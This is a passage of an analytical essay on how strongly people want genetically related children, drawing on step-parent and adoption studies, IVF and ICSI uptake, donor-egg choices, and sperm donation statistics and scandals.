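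Social norms may shape all of these wishes. Hendriks and colleagues' respondents rated avoiding stigma lowest of all the reasons, at 1.0, but people are poor judges of how much those around them have influenced them. *'Genes versus children'* argues that fertility medicine reinforces the importance of the genetic link by taking couples with poor chances through repeated failed cycles with little thought about donation or adoption. Law can also reinforce that importance. Singapore's Court of Appeal has allowed parents given the wrong embryo or sperm to sue for "loss of genetic affinity", as *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood* recounts. Norms also differ on what can substitute for a genetic link. In a Chinese survey, *Attitudes toward posthumous assisted reproduction in China*, 54 per cent of the public and 44 per cent of IVF patients thought an adopted child could carry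 on the family line.

The differences between Sweden and Canada, and between people with and without degrees, fit the view that norms set how strong the preference for genetic children is. They don't show where the preference comes from, since a norm might be widespread because it agrees with what most people feel anyway. Either way, people want several things together: conceiving as a couple, resemblance, a secure claim to the child and descent from both partners. Only a genetic child currently provides all of these, so wanting them all leads people to pass on their genes even though few rank genes highly.

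### Do step-parents treat children differently?

Almost half of the Belgian respondents thought they would need to be a child's genetic parent to fulfil at least one wish in a group that included being a good parent and giving a child love. Hendriks and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about how they would feel. Studies of families after the child arrives can test these predictions.

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that selection had given parents a strong love for their own offspring, and that step-parents would on average feel less of it. They tested this on killings, which had the best records. *Evolutionary psychological perspectives on filicide are applicable in modern-day Norway* reports that children killed in Detroit in 1972 were 100 times as likely to have lived with a step-parent as with two genetic parents, and that children killed in Canada between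 1974 and 1983 were 70 times as likely. These ratios compare very small risks. Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, reported that Canadian stepfathers beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers, but that was still fewer than one death a year for every 3,000 children living with a stepfather.

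Daly and Perry don't think killing stepchildren is an adaptation in humans, though killing infants seems to be one in male langur monkeys that take over a troop. Such killings are very rare among humans, they invite revenge or punishment, and the injuries that often precede them only make the child harder to care for. Daly and Perry see them as the extreme end of a general tendency to invest less in stepchildren. Ordinary households give better evidence of that tendency. The economist Anne Case and her collaborators found that American children with stepmothers had fewer medical check-ups and less money spent on food than their family income would predict, while children with stepfathers received less for large expenses such as tuition.

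Critics reply that stepfathers differ from other fathers in ways unrelated to genes. According to Medical Xpress (2018), researchers at the University of East Anglia and the University of Essex compared English and Welsh homicide records from 2000 to 2015 with population surveys and concluded that a father's age mattered more than whether he was the biological father. Young men are more violent in general, so a younger group of stepfathers would kill more often even if they loved the children just as much. Daly has published a rebuttal.

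Sweden used to be the standard counterexample, because earlier work there by the zoologist Hans Temrin and colleagues found no significant excess of stepchildren among children killed by parents. *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (Temrin, 2024) used a longer run of data, covering 174 children under fifteen killed by fathers and stepfathers between 1965 and 2009. It found that the risk for stepchildren was about twice that for children living with both biological parents, and almost six times for those under five. Both figures are still far below 100 times. The children at greatest risk, however, lived with a single father who was their biological parent.

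Temrin then looked at why the men had killed. Most had been in conflict with the child's mother, and many had a history of mental illness. Daly and Wilson's theory predicts a difference between stepfathers and biological fathers in killings that arise from conflict with the child, such as an attempt to stop a baby crying. Temrin classed only 24 deaths this way. Stepfathers were responsible for eight of them, a rate about nine times that of biological fathers.

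Stepfathers in the general population were more than twice as likely as fathers in two-parent biological families to have a record of violent crime, so a violent personality could still explain the excess. Single biological fathers had the same rate of violent records as stepfathers, but none of them killed in a conflict with the child. This is weak support for Daly and Wilson, because even at the stepfathers' rate one would expect only two or three such deaths. Temrin cites a stronger test, which looked at men with police reports for domestic violence who lived with both stepchildren and biological children. Their odds of assaulting a stepchild were twice their odds of assaulting a biological child. Comparing children who live with the same men removes most of the differences in personality. The remaining effect is real but much smaller than the ratios that made the theory famous.

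### Do adoptive parents invest less?

Gibson (2009) points out that a strict reading of kin selection makes the awkward prediction that adopted children will fare even worse than stepchildren, because a stepchild is genetically related to one adult in the house and an adopted child is usually related to nobody there.

*Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) used a large American study of young schoolchildren to compare how much parents in different kinds of family invested in them. Couples with adopted children invested the most, partly because of their circumstances. After controlling for these, they invested about as much as two biological parents and still more, in most respects, than other families. The sociologists suggest that adoptive parents make a special effort to compensate for the missing biological tie.

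Comparisons between adoptive and other families can mislead because adopters may be unusually devoted people, having gone to great trouble to become parents and passed an agency's checks. Gibson (2009) avoided this problem by studying families with at least one adopted and one genetic child. He expected parents to favour the genetic children, but they invested more in the adopted ones, who had more often been arrested, needed treatment for addiction or mental illness, or left school earlier. Gibson concluded that the parents were responding to need and did not love the adopted children more. That is probably right, but the parents still gave more to the children who could do less for their genetic fitness.

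Segal (2015) found a hint of bias in families with "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age who grow up together. When only one of the pair was adopted, that child got higher ratings for unfavourable traits, but ratings for favourable traits did not differ. The ratings might reflect favouritism, or they might be accurate, since Gibson's adopted children did have more problems.

Daly and Wilson had expected the contrast between adoption and step-parenthood. A couple who adopt set out to be parents, whereas a stepfather usually wants the mother, and the child comes with her. Daly and Perry describe his care for the child as a kind of courtship, a service to his new partner that he may come to resent if she doesn't seem to appreciate it. Adopted children and stepchildren are both unrelated to the adults raising them, so relatedness can't explain why adopted children do so much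 better. The two groups of adults differ in whether they wanted a child.

Adoption is therefore a clear case of parental drive operating without its usual genetic benefit. Suppose Marta had adopted a girl after failing to conceive again. Her relatedness to the girl, the r in Hamilton's rule, would be zero, so nothing she did for the girl could add to her fitness. Her relatedness to her sister's boys is 1/4, so a fitness maximiser would have skipped the adoption and spent the money on them. Hardly any adoptive parent reasons like that. But few people adopt, and those who do have often already had genetic children or tried to, so adoption has little effect on how many genes a population's parents pass on.

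### Helping other relatives

Madsen and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, tested whether people also favor closer relatives when helping wider kin. Participants in Britain and South Africa held a painful position, sitting against a wall without a chair. The longer they lasted, the more one of their relatives received. In both countries, people endured more for close relatives than for distant ones. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the pain was real and the researchers chose who would benefit.

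The pattern fits Hamilton's rule, which predicts that people will sacrifice more for those they are more closely related to, but it doesn't show that anyone was calculating relatedness. People usually know a brother better than a cousin and owe him more, and they could stay against the wall longer for him out of affection alone. If selection shaped how people treat their kin, though, it probably did so through affection.

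### Two thought experiments

Real choices almost never separate a child's genes from everything that comes with them, so Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use a thought experiment in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The person keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would take it once it proved safe and cheap. They conclude that people like having children and families, and perhaps like passing on some of their traits, but don't care about DNA.

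I would guess they are right about what parents would do. But the treatment also offers a large health benefit, so a mother who cared somewhat about her genes, and much more about her son's health, would accept it too. The case therefore shows that genes matter less than a long healthy life. Testing whether genes matter at all would require offering the swap without any benefit.

The treated son is also still the child his parents conceived, unlike the adopted or donor-conceived child whom most of the Belgian respondents doubted they would want. A person who cares about descent can consistently turn down a stranger's baby and accept the treatment. Until someone invents such a treatment, wanting descendants and wanting copies of one's genes lead to the same choices. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about what happens once one exists. They argue that whenever technology has offered people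 more of what they like, people have taken it, whatever it did to their fitness. Contraception fits that description, but donor gametes fit it less well, because couples who could have a genetic child seldom choose them.

The other case, from Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, is an offer to be killed right now and replaced by something made of your atoms that will work as hard as possible to spread your genes. Someone who cared only about inclusive fitness would think this an excellent offer, but almost everyone else finds it horrible. Soares uses the case to argue that humans are not literally fitness maximisers, and for that purpose it seems decisive. But it doesn't show how much people care about their genes. A devoted father might also refuse to die so that a tireless machine could look after his children, and nobody would conclude that he was indifferent to them.

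A commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* objected that asking people what they would do in hypothetical situations can't reveal what their minds are optimising. Admitting that you would give up your love of beauty, or your life, for more descendants would make you a less attractive partner and friend, so even a true fitness maximiser would say no. Another commenter replied that people can consult their own feelings in private. The first answered that people are imperfect liars, so a maximiser that had to deceive others would do better to deceive itself too, and its private answer would also be no.

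The objection is sound for what people say about their motives, including their answers to the Belgian questionnaires, where "a natural process" is a more respectable reason than "my bloodline". But people who hid the aim of spreading their genes, even from themselves, would still have to act on it, and the result should be extra children. There is no sign of them in the Swedish records, where people stopped at 1.7 children on average. Adoptive parents who give the most to the child with none of their genes are also hard to explain as secret maximisers.

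## What does the demand for fertility treatment show?

Fertility patients' choices are some of the best evidence of how much people want a genetic child, because treatment takes money, time and often a good deal of discomfort, while answering a questionnaire takes little effort. Many patients also have to choose between a slim chance of a child who is genetically theirs and a better chance of one conceived with someone else's eggs or sperm.

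### How common is treatment?

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs, an embryologist mixes them with sperm in a dish, and the clinic transfers an embryo to her womb, often freezing any others. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. In 1992 a Belgian team announced the first births from ICSI (intracytoplasmic sperm injection), in which the embryologist injects a single sperm directly into the egg. ICSI can work even when a man's sperm are too few or too weak to enter an egg on their own.

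*How many infants have been born with the help of assisted reproductive technology?* (Adamson, Creighton and colleagues, 2025) estimated that these techniques produced 10 to 13 million babies between 1978 and 2018, according to Lyne (2025) in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*. ScienceAlert gives a preliminary figure of 3 to 4 million more for 2018 to 2023. Lyne puts the rate at one baby every 35 seconds, or about 900,000 a year. National registries report 769,977 a year but probably miss about a quarter of treatment, according to the *ART Fact Sheet* (2025) from ESHRE, the European professional society for the field, so the true number could be around a million. IVF therefore accounts for 0.7 or 0.8 per cent of the roughly 130 million births a year worldwide.

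The share is several times higher in some rich countries. *Fertility treatment 2024* (HFEA, 2026), the annual statistics of the UK's fertility regulator, reports that about 21,400 babies came from IVF in 2024. They made up 3.2 per cent of all UK births, up from under 1.4 per cent in 2004. In the United States, IVF accounted for 95,860 babies in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of births, according to a press release from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025). Denmark had already reached about 3 per cent by 1999, when France was at 1.4 per cent, according to *Men Medically Assisted to Reproduce* (de La Rochebrochard, 2003).

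Most British patients pay for treatment themselves, usually several thousand pounds a cycle. The National Health Service (NHS) funded only 28 per cent of IVF cycles in 2024, and the share ranged from 25 per cent in England to 54 per cent in Scotland. Success depends heavily on age. Among women using their own eggs, 38 per cent of embryos transferred to patients aged 18 to 34 led to a birth, compared with 8 per cent at ages 43 to 44, according to HFEA figures. At 8 per cent, a woman would need about twelve transfers on average to have one baby, and few women of that age produce close to that many usable embryos.

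Many patients give up. De La Rochebrochard describes a study of 2,056 couples who started IVF at an English clinic. About 43 per cent achieved a pregnancy, which usually led to a birth, and 56 per cent left without a pregnancy. Only 1 per cent went through four failed attempts. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of couples would have a baby if they kept going for four attempts, so many who left would probably have succeeded. Whether a couple tried a second time depended on how they rated their chances and whether they could pay.

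### What happened when infertile men could father children?

Before ICSI, a man with very poor sperm had little chance of having a genetic child. Conventional IVF did not help much, because it fertilised only 18 per cent of eggs with severely abnormal sperm, compared with 72 per cent with normal sperm. His partner could still conceive easily through donor insemination, in which a clinic places a donor's sperm in her womb or cervix. ICSI gave him a new way to have a genetic child but did little to change her options. If couples mainly wanted a baby, we would expect many to have kept using donor insemination after ICSI became available, since it is simpler and cheaper.

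French clinics kept unusually good records. ICSI rose from 7 per cent of IVF there in 1994 to 50 per cent by 2000. The table gives de La Rochebrochard's figures for treatment with donor sperm over the same period.

| Year | Donor insemination cycles | IVF cycles with donor sperm | Babies from donor sperm (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 20,958 | 2,329 | 2,095 |
| 1994 | 16,887 | 1,921 | 1,860 |
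| 1996 | 10,539 | 1,254 | 1,165 |
| 1998 | 8,145 | 1,294 | 1,001 |

Donor insemination was already declining before ICSI spread, from a peak of nearly 24,000 cycles in 1986, so ICSI can't explain the whole fall. But births from donor sperm fell by 46 per cent in the four years after 1994, compared with 11 per cent in the four years before. IVF with donor sperm fell too, so couples hadn't simply switched to that. Even before ICSI, some men with moderately poor sperm were probably using IVF to try for a genetic child, which may explain part of the earlier decline. French clinics doubled the share of IVF they carried out purely for male infertility between 1986 and 1992.

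In the mid-1980s, 45 per cent of French couples using donor insemination did so because the man had too few sperm or poor ones, the problems ICSI treats best, and 53 per cent because his semen contained no sperm. The 46 per cent fall is also about the size one would expect if nearly every couple in the first group switched to ICSI and nobody else did. The match is partly luck, since surgeons can take sperm from the testicles of some men in the second group, but it suggests that only a small minority of couples who could use the man's own sperm stayed with a donor.

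Britain followed the same course. The number of babies from donor sperm fell from almost 2,400 in 1994 to about 900 in 2006, which the HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) attributes to ICSI. In 1997–98 alone, ICSI cycles rose from 6,652 to 9,295 while donor insemination fell by 11 per cent, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a fertility and genetics charity. The end of donor anonymity in 2005 could have reduced the supply of sperm, but donor insemination cycles had fallen by more than half well before then.

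A more serious rival explanation is that couples may have chosen IVF of any kind over insemination because it worked better. According to the HFEA's *IVF cycles surpass 1 million and UK fertility treatment is more successful than ever*, the birth rate per embryo transferred at ages 35 to 37 rose from 6 per cent in 1991 to 25 per cent in 2019. That would explain a gradual shift over decades, but not a halving in four years that coincided with ICSI, or the simultaneous fall in IVF with donor sperm.

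Price can't explain the French result either, because social security paid for treatment. De La Rochebrochard calls the switch economically paradoxical, since donor insemination was much more cost-effective. In the United States, where patients paid, some couples used donor sperm only because they couldn't afford ICSI.

A fertile woman whose husband is infertile passes on half her genes to a child whether she uses donor insemination or ICSI, but ICSI requires hormone injections and egg collection and exposes her to more risk. Yet when American researchers asked couples with an infertile man to choose, the wives preferred ICSI as strongly as their husbands did, though they more often worried about their own health. A woman trying only to spread her genes would have chosen the donor, particularly if her husband's infertility might be hereditary. The wives' choice is consistent with the Belgian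 questionnaires, in which people cared more about their partner's genetic link to the child than about their own.

These couples may have wanted to avoid social trouble as well as to have a genetically related child. In a 1976 French survey, 23 per cent of those who opposed donor insemination objected that the child would belong only to the mother. Studies in other countries found men more inclined than women to keep the use of a donor secret. A man might choose ICSI so that nobody could question whether he was the father, out of concern for his standing and family relations.

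The popularity of ICSI is much weaker evidence than the fall in donor insemination. American clinics used ICSI in 36 per cent of cycles in 1995 and 76 per cent in 2012, but most of the growth was in couples without male infertility, according to *The Impact of Intracytoplasmic Sperm Injection in Non-Male Factor Infertility*. Those couples would have used the man's sperm anyway.

Donor sperm use has since recovered, but the patients are different. British births from donor sperm more than tripled to over 2,800 between 2006 and 2019, mainly because more single women and female couples sought treatment after a change in the law. By 2024 single women made up 51 per cent of donor insemination patients and women in female couples 42 per cent. *Estimates of Donated Sperm Use in the United States* (Arocho, Lozano and Halpern, 2019) found from survey data that American use fell between 1995 and 2013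 and then rose steeply. Donor sperm lets women without a male partner have a genetic child of their own. Some female couples pay for reciprocal IVF, a more invasive treatment in which one woman carries an embryo made from the other's egg. They choose it so that both have a biological part in having the child, although the woman who carries the baby passes on no genes to it.

Some heterosexual couples still use donors, and they accounted for 44 per cent of British IVF cycles with donor sperm between 2016 and 2020. Some men produce no usable sperm, and their partners generally still want to conceive.

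### Own eggs or a donor's?

An older woman faces a harder choice than an infertile man, because her own eggs may still work, though they rarely do. According to HFEA figures for 2018 and 2019, patients aged 43 to 50 had a birth from 5 per cent of embryos made with their own eggs. With donor eggs, which usually come from younger women, the rate was above 30 per cent for patients of every age.

Someone who mainly wanted a baby would switch to donor eggs by 43 at the latest. In 2020, nearly half of IVF treatments at ages 45 to 50 used donor eggs. Patients aged 43 to 44 were only about a third as likely to use them, although their chances with their own eggs were hardly better than those of the older group. Roughly five out of six patients aged 43 to 44 were therefore accepting about a sixth of the chance of a baby that donor eggs would have given them.

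Working out what a fitness maximiser would do is instructive. Suppose Marta had gone to a clinic at 43 to try for a second child. Each embryo from her own eggs would have had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a child with half her genes, worth

0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025

of a gene copy on average. A stranger's egg would have given her a much better chance of a baby, but it would have been worth nothing to her genes. If a much younger sister had donated the egg, the child would have been related to Marta as a niece, and each embryo would have been worth

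0.30 × 1/4 = 0.075.

So using her sister's eggs would have passed on three times as many of Marta's genes, on average, as using her own. Any donor egg would have given her husband 0.30 × 1/2, or 0.15 of a copy, six times as much as Marta's eggs. A couple who keep trying with the woman's own eggs can expect to pass on fewer of his genes than they could with a donor's, and fewer of hers too if she has a young sister willing to donate. This is what people would do if they wanted a child who came from both of them.

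Money may also keep women from using donor eggs. The NHS funded 11 per cent of IVF cycles with donor eggs between 2016 and 2020, compared with 40 per cent of cycles using a couple's own eggs and sperm. Few women qualify for funding at 43 anyway, but a donor egg adds to the bill. In an HFEA survey, 82 per cent of patients who had used donor eggs, sperm or embryos said it was important that the donor's ethnicity matched theirs, and a suitable donor can be hard to find. Some women go abroad, where donor eggs are cheaper, and British statistics don't count them. Others may not know how poor their chances are with their own eggs. The proportion who knowingly accept poor odds to have a genetic child must therefore be below five in six, but it would have to be far lower to make the preference look weak.

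### Mitochondrial donation, surrogacy and sperm from the dead

Mitochondrial donation comes close to isolating the wish for a genetic link. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have 37 genes that children inherit from their mother. Faults in these genes can cause severe or fatal disease. A woman who carries such faults could have a healthy baby using a donor's egg. In mitochondrial donation, doctors instead fertilise her own egg, move the parents' chromosomes into a donor's fertilised egg whose chromosomes they have removed, and transfer the embryo to her womb. The child gets the 37 mitochondrial genes from the donor and nearly all the rest from the couple. Press reports, including ScienceAlert's, described the first eight UK births, reported in 2025, as "three parent" babies.

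Mitochondrial donation and ordinary egg donation both require a donor's egg, and both let the woman carry the baby and her partner be its genetic father. The only benefit of adding the mitochondrial procedure is that the child inherits her chromosomes. For that, she accepts a new technique with uncertain long-term effects and some risk of passing on faulty mitochondria. Eight births are too few to show how common this preference is among carriers, many of whom may choose ordinary egg donation or no children. The genetic link, and the likeness that comes with it, must matter a great deal to those who choose mitochondrial donation.

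Surrogacy lets a woman who can't carry a pregnancy have a child from her own egg. It is rare in Britain, where the HFEA has recorded 230 to 250 surrogates a year having IVF since 2017. The low number reflects British law as much as demand, because surrogates can't charge more than reasonable expenses and courts won't enforce surrogacy agreements. Some couples go abroad for this reason, and a few very rich people have used surrogates to have very large families.

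Doctors can also retrieve sperm from a man shortly after his death and freeze it for ICSI. In Israel, demand rose sharply after the attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, and the health ministry let parents of dead men request retrieval without first going to court. Both widows and parents have requested it. A grandchild carries a quarter of a grandparent's genes on average, and an adopted child couldn't satisfy the parents' request, so the request is consistent with an interest in descendants. But bereaved parents mostly talk about keeping something of their son, a wish that doesn't require any interest in genes. Retrieval is also easy to request in the first hours of grief, while using the sperm requires a woman willing to have the child and, for parents, a court's approval, so births will probably be far fewer than retrievals.

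### Why do patients stop at one or two?

People willing to go through four cycles of IVF for a first child seldom go through four more for a third. If the desire for genetic children had no natural limit, fertility patients would be among the people most likely to have big families, since they have already shown how much treatment they will go through to have a child. But they seem to want as many children as everyone else does, which in most places is about two.

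Few people who have spent years trying to have a genetic child are willing to have one that they wouldn't raise. Fertility patients often have frozen embryos left when they decide their family is complete. Another child would require only a transfer, without new hormones or egg collection, yet many couples eventually let the clinic discard the embryos. They could also donate them to another couple. A child born this way would carry half of each donor's genes, and somebody else would raise it, so a fitness maximiser would be eager to donate. In 2019 just over 200 British babies came from donor embryos, but HFEA records suggest that as few as 2 per cent of these, about four babies, came from embryos a couple had donated. Clinics made the others from separately donated eggs and sperm.

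Patients have accepted fewer twins as well. IVF in France in the 1990s produced 127 to 130 children for every 100 deliveries because clinics transferred several embryos at once. British clinics now transfer a single embryo in 84 per cent of cases, and only 3.2 per cent of births are multiple. The change makes medical sense because twins are more likely to be born early or die, and regulators pushed for it. Few patients seem to have complained about losing the chance to have two babies at once.

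A sceptic can also say that much of the demand exists only because people waited to have children. Women starting IVF in Britain in 2022 were 35.1 years old on average, while the average age at first birth in England and Wales was 29.2, according to the HFEA. IVF accounted for 11 per cent of UK births to women aged 40 to 44 in 2023, according to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2023*. Many of these women spent their most fertile years avoiding pregnancy, as Marta did, and a strong wish for a genetic child at 38 is weak evidence of what they wanted at 25.

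The point is fair, but the six-year gap exaggerates it. Women who conceive easily at 29 never appear in the clinic figures, and patients have often tried for a year or more and then waited for treatment. Infertility also has causes unrelated to the woman's age. In a French survey of 1,686 couples who consulted a doctor in the late 1980s, the man contributed to the problem in 58 per cent of cases and was the only cause in 20 per cent.

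It is harder to tell what the many people who don't seek treatment want. De La Rochebrochard notes that of every 100 young couples who try to conceive, 15 to 20 haven't succeeded after a year. Some conceive later without help. Others never go to a doctor, or go and decide against IVF, and clinic records can't show how many of them badly wanted a child. In 1998, IVF use in Europe ranged from about 1 cycle per 10,000 women of childbearing age in Russia to 66 in Denmark. De La Rochebrochard compared use with birth rates, permanent childlessness and health spending, and found no clear relationship with any of them. The gap is surely too large to reflect only how much Russians and Danes wanted genetic children. Whether clinics existed, who paid and whether people found IVF acceptable probably explain most of it, so low use is poor evidence that infertile people don't mind.

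### How much does treatment add to births?

IVF accounts for 3.2 per cent of UK births, but this is an upper limit on what it adds, because some patients are subfertile rather than sterile and would have conceived anyway, if more slowly. If, for illustration, a quarter of patients would have done so, IVF would add about 2.4 per cent. Donor insemination contributes another 0.1 per cent.

In the United States, IVF accounts for 2.6 per cent of a fertility rate of 1.6, or about 0.04 of a child per woman, which is 0.02 of a gene copy. The average American woman passes on 0.8 of a copy, 4.2 less than the Hutterite figure, so IVF closes about half of one per cent of the gap. Worldwide, IVF adds less than 0.02 of a child per woman.

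Cheaper and better treatment could raise these numbers several times over, but they would still be small because most people can conceive without help and stop at two children. Treatment might even reduce births if the prospect of it encourages some women to wait until their forties, when treatment with their own eggs seldom works.

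## What do sperm donors and people with dozens of children show?

Infertile patients often go to great expense to have one or two genetic children. A healthy man can have more than that for almost nothing by donating to a sperm bank and letting other people raise the children. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to test human motives in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They observe that people compete for promotions and Ivy League places far more than for chances to donate, and that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If men wanted copies of their genes above all, they would compete to donate and pay for the chance.

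Sperm banks seek out donors. A bank in China's Henan province advertises in newspapers and on social media, according to *A longitudinal study of semen quality among Chinese sperm donor candidates*. American banks have paid finder's fees, according to *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay that encourages men to donate. Britain relies heavily on sperm imported from Denmark and the United States, according to the University of Sheffield's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors*.

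### How hard is it to become a donor?

The shortage is due partly to lack of interest and partly to banks accepting very few applicants. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, traced everyone who applied to Cryos International, a large sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. All the authors work for Cryos or advise it. Only 444 of the applicants, or 3.8 per cent, ended up with sperm that the bank could release.

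| Stage | Men at the start | Bank turned away | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online application | 11,712 | 1,372 | 4,230 |
| Semen test | 5,996 | 1,312 | 25 |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 1,782 | 2,042 |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 82 | 12 |
| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 135 | 2 |
| Donating and final checks | 604 | 40 | 120 |

The bank put another 114 applicants on a waiting list. Other banks are also selective. A clinic in Newcastle accepted 3.6 per cent of applicants. The Henan bank examined only men who were at least 168 cm tall and had attended college, and accepted 23 per cent of them. Of a group of 134 would-be donors in *Associations of Lifestyle Factors with Cadmium and Nickel in Seminal Fluid*, only 15 had good enough semen to go further. Cryos once had more sperm from redheads than its customers wanted.

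So the test is weaker than it sounds. A short man with a family history of Huntington's disease has no reason to apply to be a sperm donor, however much he cares about his genes, so the fact that he doesn't apply tells us little about his motives.

But 55 per cent of the Cryos applicants dropped out, while the bank turned away 40 per cent. Nearly all the Danes who dropped out did so before the semen test, and many of them may never have been serious. In the United States, more than half of the dropouts had already passed the test. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of these men only wanted a free semen test, or didn't want to disclose information requested in the questionnaire. Some must have read the questions and guessed that they would fail. Even so, about 2,000 men learned that their sperm was good enough and then left without completing a form.

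It's possible to estimate what they gave up. Cryos's director has said that the average donor there will have 25 children, according to *The Morality of Sperm Donation*. For an average applicant, the expected number of children was therefore

0.038 × 25 = 0.95.

A man determined to complete the process would have had better odds. If the men who dropped out would have passed the remaining checks as often as those who stayed, his chance of acceptance was about 14 per cent, and he could expect 3.4 children. These figures are probably too high, since the dropouts must have included many who would have failed. But even at the lower figure, a man who applied could expect to pass on about as many gene copies as he would by having another child at home. Marta's husband, in the running example, could have expected to match his daughter's contribution by applying at twenty-five and donating if the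 bank accepted him.

Men accepted as donors do face some burdens. Sperm banks typically ask for a sample every week for six months to a year, and donors have to abstain from sex for about two days before each visit. Girlfriends may object, and a grown child may one day find the donor. These are sensible reasons for an ordinary man not to donate, but they would hardly deter someone whose main goal was to spread his genes, since raising a single child takes far more time and effort.

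Most men never apply to donate sperm. Denmark has roughly a million men of a suitable age, and 5,878 applied to Cryos there in two years, or about 0.6 per cent. Some others will have gone to a different bank or applied in another year, but expecting to be rejected is unlikely to explain why the rest didn't apply, since few men know how good their sperm is until it's tested.

Cryos also paid donors about €65 to €70 per ejaculate, and only once it had certified the sample. This suggests that too few suitable men would donate unpaid. It doesn't prove that nobody would, because the banks want particular men and want them to come back every week. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* models an unpaid system and assumes that only 15 per cent of men who know of the need would be willing to donate, and that 3 per cent would come forward for screening.

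Women can take the same test by donating eggs, although this requires the same hormones and egg collection as IVF. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) covers applicants to Cryos in Florida during the same two years. The bank paid $5,000 or $5,500 per donation and accepted 2.5 per cent of applicants. Only 26 per cent of the women dropped out, compared with 61 per cent of the American men, but much of this gap arises because the bank rejected half the women on the initial form, before they had much chance to drop out. Among applicants who got past that form, about 54 per cent of the women and 68 per cent of the men dropped out. Each egg donation usually goes to one or two recipients, so a woman can't have anything like 25 children this way.

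### Limits on children per donor

Most countries with fertility clinics limit how many families or children can come from one donor. Belgium allows six families per donor and Britain ten, while ESHRE has proposed a maximum of 50, according to Bibaleze's *Rakotvorna sperma*, which relays BBC reporting. The limits protect children from unknowingly partnering with a half-sibling and stop a harmful genetic variant from spreading widely.

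Limits on sperm donation still allow a man to have many children. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* cites English records of 500 anonymous donors who each had ten or more children. Together they had 6,111, an average of 12 each, which is more than the Hutterite women had. A donor can also legally exceed a national limit, because each country counts only its own families and sperm banks export. At Cryos, an accepted donor can cap the number of children, and he signs a separate consent form for every country where the bank may use his sperm, so a man maximising his fitness would sign them all.

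National limits also fail. The Danish company European Sperm Bank began paying a student to donate in 2005, and women used his sperm for about 17 years, according to SDNA's *Σοκ από διεθνή έρευνα*. In December 2025 a group of public broadcasters reported that he had at least 197 children through 67 clinics in 14 countries. Belgium had 53 of them, born to 38 women. The donor is healthy, but up to a fifth of his sperm carries a damaged copy of TP53, a gene that helps prevent cancer. Other outlets say nobody knows how many of the children inherited it. The Brussels Times' *Cancer risk passed on to some 197 children by sperm donor* states that all of them did, which can't be right if most of his sperm is unaffected. By the time of the broadcasters' report, doctors had found the variant in 23 children, ten of whom had cancer, and some have died.

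Another case came to light in 2026. Cryos had sent a Danish donor's sperm to 24 countries, and the donor had a probably harmful variant in COL3A1, a gene involved in building blood vessels. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026) reports 53 children in 39 Belgian families. Two Belgian clinics had broken the limit of six, one of them twenty times, according to the same newspaper's *Another 53 children in Belgium conceived with sperm from Danish donor* (2026).

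Belgium's health minister responded to the TP53 case by calling for a European database and international limits (Magyar Hírlap, *200 gyermeknek adományozott spermát*, 2025). A Danish official review has since found many points at which warnings about a donor's genes can fail to get through (B.T., *Styrelse ser risiko for fejl i sager om sygdomme hos sæddonorer*, 2026). Several Danish sperm banks also face police complaints (Hole, *Flere sædbanker politianmeldt*, 2026), but no court has ruled on these allegations.

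A very large number of children is poor evidence that a donor wanted them. The TP53 donor has passed on nearly a hundred gene copies, about twenty times the Hutterite figure, but nobody has suggested that he set out to. The bank and the clinics decided how widely to use his sperm. Donors are often surprised by how many children they have. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes a donor in Texas who was told to expect about five children and later discovered that some donors had dozens, and another who learned that he had 70.

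### Why men donate

*Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* reports that studies most often find donors want money, are curious about their sperm quality or wish to help. Some donors also tell researchers that they want to procreate. Motives vary among donors, who may include both students who need cash and fathers who have seen friends struggle to conceive.

Men can also donate through websites that put them directly in touch with women. These sites have no height requirement, usually offer no pay, and don't enforce a limit on the number of families per donor. *Online sperm donation* (Freeman et al., 2016) surveyed 383 donors registered with Pride Angel, a British site co-founded by one of the researchers. The men were aged 18 to 69 and said their motives were altruistic. Only 110 had given sperm, and 70 had at least one child from it. Eighteen of the 70 were in contact with a child.

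More men had registered on such sites than with clinics, so the clinics' rules keep out some willing donors. The 273 who had never donated may have included men whom no woman chose, which would mean there is some competition to donate. Heterosexual men were the most likely to want to conceive through sex, which suggests some had another motive. However, 94 per cent of those with children had used artificial insemination.

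A donor's stated wish to help is as hard to check as the motives people gave in the Belgian questionnaires. But a man who only wanted childless people to have babies should be just as pleased to recruit a better donor as to donate himself, and researchers could ask donors whether they would be.

### Men who evaded the limits

Some sperm donors have gone to considerable trouble to have more children than guidelines allow. In April 2023 a court in The Hague banned a Dutch man from donating sperm to any more prospective parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each breach. The court found that he had between 550 and 600 children. He had donated to many clinics and through the internet, and had misled parents about how many children he already had. Dutch guidelines at the time allowed 25 children per donor.

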